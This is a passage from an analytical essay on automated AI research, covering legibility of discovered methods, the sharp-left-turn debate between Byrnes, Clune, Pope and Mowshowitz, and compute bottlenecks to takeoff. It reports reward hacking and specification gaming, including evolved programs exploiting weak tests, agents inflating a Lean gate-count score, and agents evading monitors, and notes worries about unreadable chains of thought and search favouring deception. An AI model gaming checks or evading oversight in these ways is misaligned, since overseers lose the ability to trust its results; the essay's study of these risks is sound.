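Gating helped even with no function, while changing the function alone did not, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the multiplication. Shazeer did not explain why multiplying helps and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons as poorly understood.

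*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found that the GELU gate, a person's unexplained idea, reduced a model's final loss from 1.865 to 1.807. The Evolved Transformer, which evolutionary architecture search produced, did worse in the same comparison, with a loss of 1.890, though it used about an eighth less computation than the ordinary transformer.

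Ali Rahimi complained about this way of working in 2017, when he and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his speech, he compared the field to alchemy. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers were collecting tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also says that researchers' demand for theory led them to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that the networks worked.

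Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they hadn't meant the word "alchemy" as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem was less a lack of theory than a lack of simple experiments and theorems that researchers could use to explain their findings to one another.

LeCun's history is also a fair defence of automated search, since an unexplained discovery can still be useful. But Carnot's theory of heat engines came about half a century after Watt's engine, and if an automated search produces new methods every week, theorists may never catch up.

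### Reading, explaining and tracing the results

The human example belongs in the same table as the automated ones:

| Result | Can people read it? | Can they explain why it works? | What does the record contain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer's gated layers | Yes | Poorly | Scores for eight variants |
| AmoebaNet | Yes | Partly | Random changes and scores |
| AutoML-Zero's best program | After tidying | Mostly | Random changes and scores |
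| Lion | After tidying | Partly | Random changes and scores |
| DiscoRL | No | Partly, through experiments | Gradient steps |
| AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method | Only as a table of numbers | They can check it but can't see why 48 is enough | Edits with comments, some contradictory |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's agents | Yes | Mostly | Every change, including failures |
| Methods from Anthropic's August agents | Yes | Partly | Reasons written before each result |

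Readability is common because most of these systems searched over programs or diagrams. DiscoRL, whose learning rule is a network, is the exception.

Explaining why a discovery works is harder, and how well people can do it varies more. Google's engineers could understand AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule within minutes. Later theory about Lion showed what the optimizer does but did not settle why it sometimes beats AdamW. Shazeer's layers would rank near the bottom of the table for explanation, even though a person designed them and the change fits on one line.

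Random mutation can leave a complete history of the changes it made, but that history contains no reasons because the changes were random. A language model gives reasons for its changes, though they are not always correct. As with human research, outsiders also tend to see only the successful results.

### Thompson's circuit

The classic case of a result that was hard to understand is older than all these systems. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described evolving a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. Software could rewire the chip's components, called cells, and the search used 100 of them in one corner.

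The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two. A cell responds within a few billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally use a clock to measure such a long interval. Thompson provided no clock, but after several thousand generations the circuit could tell the tones apart.

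To find out how the evolved circuit worked, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether it still functioned. Most cells made no difference, but a few mattered even though no wiring connected them to the output. He suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. He had dropped the usual design rules so that evolution could exploit the chip's physics, but he had not intended these particular effects.

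People could therefore read the whole wiring diagram and still miss part of the mechanism. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it elsewhere on the chip or when the temperature changed too much. Every test during the search had used the same corner of the same chip, so depending on that corner's peculiarities did not lower a circuit's score.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many surprising results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, a program had to bring a simulated aircraft to a stop while putting little force on it. The winning program applied a force so large that its value overflowed and the simulator recorded it as almost zero.

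These two programs cheated, but anyone who looks at them can see how. Thompson's circuit performed the task he set, but he could not fully explain how. Reward hacking and illegibility are separate problems, and checking for one won't necessarily reveal the other.

### Why useless parts survive

Selection by score removes whatever lowers the score, but an extra line of code that has no effect may survive. Later changes can then depend on that line, so that deleting it does harm. Designs can also come to depend on accidents of the test environment, as happened with Thompson's chip.

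In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026), language-model agents designed programs to solve 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle has many conditions, called clauses, that each involve three true-or-false variables, and the program must find values that satisfy them all. After 414 designs, the best one needed about 25 times fewer steps than a tuned baseline on puzzles with 1,810 variables.

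Its main addition is a term that gives stubborn clauses an extra push:

push = strength × *g*<sub>1</sub> × *g*<sub>2</sub> × *g*<sub>3</sub> × *g*<sub>4</sub> × *g*<sub>5</sub>

Each *g* is a gate that reduces the push unless some condition holds. For example, one gate's condition is that the clause has gone unsatisfied for a long time. Two gates depend on *s*, the program's short-term memory of a clause. The first shuts off the push once *s* exceeds 0.091. The second is a safety gate meant to weaken the push when *s* gets too high, but it only starts to take effect at around 0.5, where the first gate has already reduced the push to zero.

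*Supplementary Information for "Scientific discovery as meta-optimization"* calls this safety gate "almost redundant" and gives its constants, which make it possible to work out how little it does. In the range where the push is active, the gate's lowest value is

1/(1 + e<sup>−(0.531 − 0.091)/0.107</sup>) ≈ 0.98,

so it never weakens the push by more than about 2%. It survived because the agents' designs earned points for performance and lost none for length.

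This program also grew more complex and then simpler. Over many rounds, the agents added to the push until one version had 183 lines and 24 adjustable settings, yet it could only solve puzzles with up to 320 variables. A language model then removed most of the additions and returned to an early version with three gates, which left 118 lines and 13 settings. The new version couldn't solve puzzles as large as the best earlier versions had, but its descendants solved the largest in the search.

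Random mutation would be very unlikely to delete so much at once and leave a working program. A search like autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, would have rejected the simplification if it had started from one of those better versions.

### Volume, speed and unreadable reasoning

Automated research can also become hard to follow for reasons unrelated to blind search, such as volume. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Google зібрала ШІ-агентів у команди*, one of Google's agent systems generated about 1.8 million lines of Lean to put a famous set of theorems into a form a computer can check. Someone reading ten lines a minute would need 3,000 hours to get through them, even if every line were clear.

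Much of the output may also be worthless. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that, in a test, a mathematics agent called Aletheia tried 700 open problems and only 6.5% of its answers were useful. At that rate, a mathematician would have to examine about 15 answers to find a useful one.

Speed causes a similar problem. Autoresearch runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 288 a day. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each one would need all 24 hours. People instead check a sample or read a summary, and they may not notice a bad change until the agent has built many others on top of it.

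The agents' reasoning may also become harder to read, a concern OpenAI raised in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. This would mainly affect the record of how a result was found. An agent could still produce a clear ten-line program, but people would no longer know which alternatives it had considered or whether it had noticed a flaw in the test.

These causes need different solutions. More reviewers could deal with the volume, and a slower pace would give them time to work, but neither would help anyone read DiscoRL's weights.

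### The argument of "The Legibility Problem"

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026), a computational biologist, predicts that AI systems will make scientific discoveries that people can't understand. Carter draws the comparison with chess, where for a time a person working with a computer could beat either one alone. By 2017 a human partner added nothing to the best engines, and players now trust moves that make no sense to them. Carter expects the same to happen in science, especially once AI agents form research communities and develop concepts of their own.

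Carter warns that discoveries could go unused. A discovery is useful only once laboratories, hospitals or regulators can act on it, and Carter argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Carter therefore wants archives designed for AI findings and systems that translate them into terms people can understand.

Carter's own example of metformin shows that the claim about deployment is wrong if taken literally. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over some 70 years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter replies that the drug came from a long chain of human experiments, including clinical trials. That is true, but those trials established that the drug was safe and effective, not how it worked, and an AI discovery could go through the same trials. Shazeer's layers also came into wide use without an explanation.

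Carter also says legibility is a matter of degree, and a weaker version of the claim is more convincing. To use a discovery, people need to know what it does, how to test it and when it is likely to fail. This is partly why Google preferred readable code for its scheduler.

The comparison with chess is also imperfect because people can trust a chess engine by seeing whether it wins, even if they can't follow its reasons. Few scientific questions have such an easy and reliable test. AlphaZero, the chess program that Carter cites, also learned by playing against itself, whereas the research agents here learned from human writing. Like Anthropic's agents, they often rely on published techniques instead of inventing their own concepts, although training on results could change this.

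Carter's argument about volume holds up best. Mathematicians can understand Aletheia's useful answers, but finding them takes work, and some good results may go unread among the bad ones.

### Simplicity, ablation and explanation

A simplicity score is the most direct remedy for useless parts. The search subtracts a penalty for length, so that a program's total becomes

total = performance − λ × number of lines

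If the penalty λ is 0.01 per line, a ten-line addition must improve performance by more than 0.1 to be kept. The penalty makes programs shorter and quicker to read, but a short program can still be mysterious, as Shazeer's formula shows. A high λ can also block improvements that need several additions working together, because it may remove the first addition before the others are made. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra recommend such a penalty but warn that it would need careful adjustment for this reason.

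Ablation, which means removing parts and measuring the effect, shows which parts matter on a particular test. Rahimi and several colleagues proposed it as one way for machine learning to move beyond alchemy, according to *Google AI Expert*. Shazeer's comparison did something similar by separating the gate from the smooth function. But Thompson's experiments on his circuit show the limit of the method, because he learned from them that certain cells mattered but not how.

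Removing one part at a time can also mislead. If two parts do the same job, removing only one makes no difference, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither is needed. Testing every pair would catch this but takes many more experiments. The 3-SAT program has 20 adjustable settings, so there are 190 pairs to test.

An explanation written afterwards gives people an idea they can use, provided it is true. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes a doubtful explanation of batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers. The original paper suggested that the technique worked by reducing a particular kind of shift in those signals, but did not make clear how to measure the shift. Other researchers repeated the suggestion as a well-known fact, and later work cast doubt on it.

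An explanation is more credible if it predicts something new. According to the researchers, the 3-SAT program's extra push frees clauses that have become stuck. Larger puzzles have more stuck clauses, so the program's advantage should grow with puzzle size, and it does. But the researchers already had those results when they wrote the explanation. A better test would be to remove the push and count the stuck clauses. The legibility training that Wen and colleagues propose would also need tests of this kind, or agents might learn to write convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

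### Proof without understanding

Formal proof can make people certain of a result before anyone understands it. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) details the quantum algorithms that Google DeepMind's agents proved correct in Lean. Many of these programs are too large to test on any current machine, so each had to come with a proof.

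The researchers first write a specification in Lean that defines what the program must do and how to measure the resources it uses, with blanks for the program and the proofs. The agents fill in the blanks. A separate verifier then checks every step and confirms that the agents haven't changed the specification or added assumptions. People need to read only the specification to know that an accepted program is correct.

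One task was to simulate how a fast particle slows down in the hydrogen fuel of a fusion reactor. Resource use was measured as the number of qubits, a quantum computer's units of memory, multiplied by the number of T gates, a demanding type of operation. The agents' program reduced this product by a factor of 11.8.

The verifier would have accepted this program even if nobody could explain it. In fact, Shirobokov and colleagues do explain the main idea. The earlier method described the electrons by their momentum, while the new one moves them to a grid of positions to calculate the forces between them. No more than two electrons can occupy the same point on the grid, so the program can avoid paying for impossible arrangements. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates, and the number of qubits falls from 5,650 to 4,338. Together these changes give

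(12.8 / 1.42) × (5,650 / 4,338) ≈ 11.7,

which matches the reported saving apart from rounding. The arithmetic helps a reader see where the saving comes from, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

Even proofs don't remove the need for human judgement. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted one kind of gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, but the specification was faulty, and the researchers and their agents had to revise it. The baselines are estimates from published work. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that all the figures come from the company, though outsiders can rerun the proofs because DeepMind published them.

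The improvement did not always come from proof. The largest reduction in the resources needed, a factor of 290, was for a routine that calculates the arcsine function. The agents first searched among circuits that an ordinary computer could test in seconds, which reduced the resources needed by a factor of about 260. They then used Lean to explore circuits that were hard to test, which gave a further reduction of 11%.

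The proofs were not especially easy to read either. They grew so long that the project made it easier for agents to submit improvements that also shortened the code by at least 20%. It did this to save computing time and keep the files short enough for the agents.

A proof can also establish something slightly different from what people wanted to know. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers on random data. Lean accepted the proof, but the company says in its notes that a human still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the published conjecture.

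This step would be even harder for most claims in AI research. To prove that Shazeer's gates make better language models, someone would have to define "better" and describe the training text precisely enough for Lean to check. Researchers can prove narrower claims, such as that Lion keeps a network's weights within certain limits, but they still have to train models to find out whether Lion is worth using.

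## Whether automated search would recreate an evolutionary jump

People who expect a sharp left turn think AI could repeat the pattern of human evolution, in which natural selection, a slow search, produced fast learners whose progress then outpaced it.

To recreate an evolutionary jump, automated search would have to design the learner, which people still mostly do themselves. Whatever caused the human jump would also have to exist in AI development.

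### The case for human design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes sets three requirements for AI development to resemble evolution:

- An outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so people look at the result and can't tell how it learns.
- The inner algorithm is the finished AI and can master new subjects by itself, as a person can learn chemistry without waiting for natural selection.

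He thinks AGI could arrive in a way that meets two of these requirements, but not all three.

Byrnes's main reason is that automated design suits algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture all the ways a truck can look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few simple principles, such as following a gradient or treating familiar things as likely to recur. He also points to the Wright brothers, who took ideas from soaring birds but didn't develop their aircraft through generations of random variation.

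A search for a complete learning algorithm would be slow because each candidate would have to learn about the world from scratch, which Byrnes guesses would take at least weeks or months. If each trial takes a month, ten years of consecutive trials would give 120 results, or at most 120 bits if each result is only "keep" or "reject". Testing 1,000 candidates at a time and keeping the best would raise this to about 1,200 bits but take a thousand times as much computing. Byrnes thinks so little information could tune a human design but not create a new one. He also doubts that programmers would wait for the search to finish, because they could learn more by studying each result and working out what to change.

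Byrnes adds that an algorithm discovered inside a neural network would run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it would have to use matrix multiplications, while ordinary code can use faster instructions built into the chip. He expects a slowdown of many orders of magnitude. One commenter thought the slowdown would be much less than tenfold, because developers can choose a network that suits their hardware.

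### The objection from evolved algorithms

Another commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring research on this kind of search, including AutoML-Zero and Co-Reyes's evolved rules for reinforcement learning. Co-Reyes's search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which seemed to be just what Byrnes said had never happened.

Byrnes replied that outer loops are slow and therefore supply few bits of information. By his calculation, the formula that Co-Reyes's search discovered contained at most 104 bits, the equivalent of 13 characters of text. To use it, he would first have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code based on what people already knew about reinforcement learning. The search space contained up to 2<sup>104</sup> formulas (about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>), but the researchers had deliberately made it able to express existing algorithms, so Byrnes wasn't surprised that the search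 rediscovered one.

This reply works better against the Co-Reyes example than against AutoML-Zero, which evolved the whole learning procedure. But AutoML-Zero's tests were extremely fast, so it doesn't contradict Byrnes's point about slow outer loops. People could also still read the algorithms it produced.

DiscoRL, from 2025, is a more serious counterexample because its gradients supplied much more information than the result of each trial. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that if any search had designed a learning algorithm from scratch, it hadn't led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL did, and people can only partly explain its learning rule. But people still chose the form of the rule, the design of the agents and the training games, so the search didn't do all of the design.

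Language models also weaken the argument about bits, which counts only the information that selection adds. A language model already contains a great deal of information about learning algorithms, so even 120 trials could lead to a substantial new design. But most of what these models propose is readable code. Byrnes's prediction of legible learning algorithms has held up for these systems, although the reason is that language models write in programming languages made for people.

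Other commenters argued that training had already produced a learning algorithm nobody designed, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Byrnes answered that it couldn't build up a large body of new knowledge this way, because its weights didn't change. One commenter suggested that an AI could write what it learned to an external memory. Research agents now use files, databases and shared forums in roughly this way.

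### Clune's case for letting search design AI

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues for giving search a much larger role. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, learns how to produce general AI. Clune contrasts this with the "manual path", in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine them. He lists more than 50 components that might be necessary, from types of memory to methods of exploration. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs, and the two components in any pair might interfere with each other.

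His proposal has three "pillars", each of which automates a different part of the work:

| Pillar | What the search designs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | The layout of the network | AmoebaNet |
| Learning algorithms | How the network learns | DiscoRL |
| Learning environments | The tasks and data it learns from | POET, an early project by Clune and colleagues |

Clune considers learning environments the hardest of these. A program that plays against itself faces steadily tougher opponents, but playing virtual football won't teach it to write poetry. Selecting directly for intelligence doesn't work either, at least at first. In an example he borrows from Stanley and Lehman, someone tries to breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail, so the scores would give no basis for choosing which ones to breed.

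He suggests scoring the environments instead. A new environment would count as useful if agents with experience of earlier environments learned it faster than beginners did, and if it was neither too easy nor too hard for them.

Clune's main evidence that learned designs beat manual ones is the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed visual features and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let networks learn the features too, and the results improved. He expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to replace manual ones too, and cites the records that architecture search held at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those records now look like weaker evidence, because the random-search controls suggested that most of the accuracy came from human choices.

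Clune's other argument is that evolution has already produced general intelligence, so this kind of process can work. But evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how much a better-designed search could avoid. He thought the AI-GA path was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain and acknowledged that the manual path needs less computation. Since 2019, large language models have progressed rapidly using an architecture designed by people and text written by people, so the evidence so far favours the manual path. The two paths are also merging, because language models now propose changes to architectures, training data and learning algorithms.

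Clune recommends research on AI-GAs, but he writes in his paper's safety section that they make a sudden jump more likely. Once a researcher combined the right components, an amount of computing that had achieved little before could start an open-ended process. He expects signs of progress beforehand but thinks a large, unexpected step is possible. The researcher responsible might not understand what had happened until afterwards.

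Clune also worries about the values such an AI would have. If agents develop by competing with each other, the search may favour deception or violence because they help an agent win. The resulting AI would probably also be a black box, hardest to understand when people most needed to understand it, though he concedes that large networks designed by people may be so opaque that the difference hardly matters. He decided to publish because he believed society should know about the risks and would probably pursue the fastest route to AI anyway.

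### Pope's explanation of the human jump

According to Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, humans jumped ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. His argument goes as follows:

1. Brains learn much faster than genes change. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step.
2. In other animals, almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Only changes to the genes carry over.
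3. Culture allowed humans to pass on part of what they learned. Even if only 1/10,000 survives, 1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000, so culture still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.
4. The jump therefore came from saving learning that had previously gone to waste. Individual brains had improved smoothly and did not suddenly become much better at learning.
5. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so they have no comparable store to release.

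A developer who copied evolution would divide the computing budget among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs and delete each one after training. Developers mostly avoid such inefficient methods, among which Pope counts neural architecture search, and get better results by putting most of the budget into one large model and using small ones to plan it. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing as the final training run. If he is right, reusing all the computing spent on tuning would have less than doubled the computing behind the final model.

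Developers do usually train a new model from scratch, which might look like the waste in evolution. But each leading model uses far more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of the new model's computing. Recovering all of their training would add only about 11%.

Pope says that an AI developer could repeat the human jump by the same mechanism only by doing three things:

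- deliberately creating an obvious inner learner whose goal leaves out human values
- giving it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer loop
- letting it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer loop

He considers this a terrible idea even for a developer who cares only about performance. He compares it to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other companies have nothing to learn from that because none of them would use landmines.

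Pope still thinks that a fast takeoff is possible. AI could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once AI contributes more than people do. AI systems could also collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly produce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. He thinks people became good at so many things because each generation widened the knowledge available to the next, so AI should gain new abilities mainly where its training data expand.

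### How much evidence the human case provides

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in October 2023 that Pope's conditions were too strict, because an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and it might not need a billion-fold advantage. He also thought that the two processes Pope believes could cause a fast takeoff closely resemble culture, because AI systems that improve other AI systems, or produce data for them, are rather like people teaching their children. Many copies of such systems working at machine speed might accelerate research by orders of magnitude, even if they took over human jobs gradually.

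Pope answered that his conditions apply only to a repeat of the evolutionary jump by the same mechanism, not to every way AI could become dangerous. He also uses "sharp left turn" to mean that AI becomes more general while existing alignment methods fail, which is more specific than rapid progress. These clarifications help his argument but also narrow it. If AI research accelerated a thousandfold, most people would care little whether the cause resembled human evolution.

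The two also disagreed about evidence. Mowshowitz pointed out that if civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years, people would take this as a reason to expect smooth progress in AI. The jump that did happen should therefore be some reason to expect a jump. Bayes' rule gives a way to check this. Let *G* be the claim that powerful learning processes generally produce jumps. Then

new odds of *G* = old odds × P(human jump | *G*) / P(human jump | not *G*).

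Pope holds that culture made the human jump almost certain whether or not *G* is true. If so, the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change.

That result depends on how sure one is about culture. Suppose someone thinks Pope's explanation has an 80% chance of being right and that, if it is wrong, the jump could have happened only if *G* is true. The fraction is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, which raises a 20% belief in *G* to about 24%. If the explanation has only a 50% chance, the fraction is 2 and the belief rises to 33%. So for anyone less than certain of Pope's explanation, the human jump is some, but not very strong, evidence of a general tendency.

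*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, another reply from the same month, gives reasons to be less certain. Animals already had ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, beavers leave dams behind, and monkeys have neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another animal do the same. If imitation was already possible, it is odd that the large benefit of passing on knowledge went unused for so long.

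The reply suggests that the decisive event may instead have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread faster than they died out. A small change can have a large effect at such a threshold. If each person who knows a technique passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, only 12% as many people will know it after 20 generations. If the average is 1.1, almost seven times as many will. Cultural evolution could then combine and improve the surviving ideas across many brains at once, which led to discoveries such as trade and complex language.

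One commenter objected that a dam or a copied movement conveys much less than speech, and in particular doesn't explain why a technique works. This is a good objection, since it is hard to improve on what earlier generations did without such explanations. It supports Pope's view that the amount of information passed on was crucial, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. If AI research has one, Pope's comparison of computing budgets wouldn't reveal it.

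### Chains of thought as short lifetimes

A later comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether newer training methods had made the comparison with evolution more apt. Many language models now work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. In some training, the model may write tens of thousands of words and then receive a single score for its answer. The chain resembles an animal's lifetime, because the model can discover a useful approach during it and lose that approach when it ends. The commenter thought that long chains on hard problems largely met Pope's conditions.

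Another commenter pointed out two differences. Training can use the contents of a chain as well as the final score, whereas natural selection has no access to an animal's memories. Each new chain also starts from a network that already contains human concepts, so the model doesn't have to begin again like a newborn. But the commenter worried that training might make the chains less readable and so harder for people to supervise.

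Chains of thought also involve far fewer learning steps than Pope's example. Even if every word in a 100,000-word chain counts as a step, the 1.2 billion updates in a human generation are 12,000 times as many. Developers also use the output of current models to train later ones, a practice Pope described in 2023 as increasingly popular. Chains of thought do restore part of his comparison, because a model loses some of what it works out, but the loss is not on the scale he described.

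### Pope's conditions and recent research systems

The automated research systems of 2025 and 2026 meet some of Pope's conditions but not the one that matters most to his argument.

| Condition for a repeat | Recent systems | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The inner learner's goal leaves out human values | Autoresearch trains models to predict text, and DiscoRL's agents follow a loss that a network defines | Mostly |
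| Billions of inner updates for each outer step | Often minutes or hours of training for each change | No |
| No supervision or limits | Time limits, fixed tests and monitors, some of which agents have evaded | Partly |

The condition about human values excludes very little. Ordinary language models also begin by learning to predict text, and that objective doesn't include human values, even though the text is full of them.

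Pope suggests checking for the billion-fold gap by looking for a part of the system that updates itself about a billion times as often as the outer loop. Autoresearch trains a model for five minutes after each change to its code, which is 3,000 updates at an assumed ten per second. At that rate, the half-hour training runs of Anthropic's August agents would have 18,000. Each run would have to last almost four years to reach 1.2 billion updates, so a developer would get only two or three outer steps per decade.

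Counting updates is crude because one update to a large model can use millions of words of text, so it may be worth far more than one update in a brain. Mowshowitz's objection also applies, since nobody has shown how large the gap must be to cause a jump. It is therefore more useful to ask whether these systems throw away what they learn.

Supervision of these systems is also incomplete, as reward hacking by Anthropic's April agents and the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. It may become less complete as agents run longer experiments with less human involvement.

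### Whether a store of lost learning exists

Research agents already keep and share much of what they find, for example in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, ASI-Evolve's database and the forum that Anthropic's agents used. The archive and the database clearly contributed to later successes.

The language models behind these agents also learned from human writing, so the agents start with a large part of human culture, which early humans lacked. Byrnes notes that early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing, and that AI programmers don't face this problem.

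Automated research therefore seems to have no huge store of discarded learning left to recover. This is an inference from how the systems work. None of these experiments measured it, and several findings could overturn it.

The most likely weakness is that written notes may preserve only a small part of what agents learn. An agent can spend six hours on a problem and leave behind a short paper and some code. Its weights usually stay the same, so the next agent can read the paper but hasn't gained any skill from the work. Users see the same limitation when a chatbot forgets what they explained in an earlier conversation. If a method that let a model learn permanently from the work of all its copies made research 100 times as productive with the same computing budget, that would show there had been a large store of unused learning.

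An experiment could test this on a smaller scale. One team of agents would share notes, and another would also retrain its common model on every member's work, with retraining counted in its budget. The inference would hold up if the second team progressed only somewhat faster, but it would look much weaker if that team's lead kept growing over many rounds.

Researchers could look for a cultural threshold by varying how much the agents share. Steady gains from more sharing would be no sign of a threshold. If sharing made little difference up to a certain level and then progress suddenly accelerated, AI research would fit the alternative account of human culture better than Pope's.

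The jump that Clune warns about could happen even if agents wasted nothing. It would come from combining the right components, so good records of earlier experiments might even help a search find the combination sooner. Autoresearch and ASI-Evolve's architecture search have produced modest gains that don't resemble such a jump. These gains are only weak evidence against a later jump because, as Clune points out, results may look modest until the last component is in place.

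## Whether search-driven research would speed up takeoff

Takeoff could be fast even without a repeat of the human jump, because AI systems do research faster than people. How fast depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Blind search needs more experiments, and therefore more computing power, than research guided by good judgement.

In interviews, five researchers from leading AI companies considered an imaginary company that had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies. The copies were as skilled as the originals and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much research labour. The researchers guessed that this would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they were very unsure. They expected most of the extra labour to go to waste because the company would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

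The interviewees did think abundant labour would get more out of each experiment. Automated researchers could remove subtle bugs, stop hopeless runs early and choose better projects. They could also focus on improvements that need no large experiment, such as better software for connecting a language model to tools. Some interviewees expected a large benefit and others a small one.

According to a remark published alongside the interviews, if progress gets stuck on architectures or settings, research will become more like a genetic algorithm, with automated researchers testing many small variants in parallel. That is plausible where tests take few resources. But a company with 900 times the labour and the same chips could also put 900 times as much thought into each experiment. This should make its research less blind, unless extra thought adds little, as Smith found when his agent reasoned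 through every test of its DNA program.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function. A common one is

*Y* = (*aC*<sup>r</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>,

where *Y* is research output, *C* is compute for experiments, *L* is labour and *a* is the weight on compute. The number *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1 they are interchangeable, and the lower *r* falls, the more a shortage of either one holds back output.

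Suppose *C* and *L* both start at 1, so that *Y* is also 1. If *L* then rises to 900 while *C* stays the same, output grows by these factors:

| *r* | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 300 | 26 |
| Close to 0 | 30 | 2 |
| −0.07 | 20 | 1.7 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Far below −1 | 1 | 1 |

These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the right *r* or *a* for AI research. With *a* = 0.5, the interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 correspond to an *r* between −1 and −0.07. When *r* is −1, the formula becomes

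*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*L*),

so even infinite labour would only double output.

Making proposals less blind changes this result because it has the same effect as adding compute. If better judgement lets a company learn as much from one experiment as it used to learn from ten, *C* is effectively 10, and output at *r* = −1 rises about 20-fold instead of 2-fold. When compute is scarce, the quality of the automated researchers' guesses therefore matters far more than their number.

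### Estimates of the compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. This strong response suggests that the two are good substitutes, and it corresponds to an *r* of about 0.61, the top row of the table.

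A second version of the model counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, since bigger models may need bigger tests. The response was about −0.1%, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero corresponds to the bottom row, where extra labour achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't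 matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Researchers also disagree about whether better algorithms would relieve the shortage. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that the same improvements also make the largest models more powerful. If a company's experiments need half as much compute but it uses the saving to train a model that is effectively twice as large, it can't run any more near-full-size tests than before.

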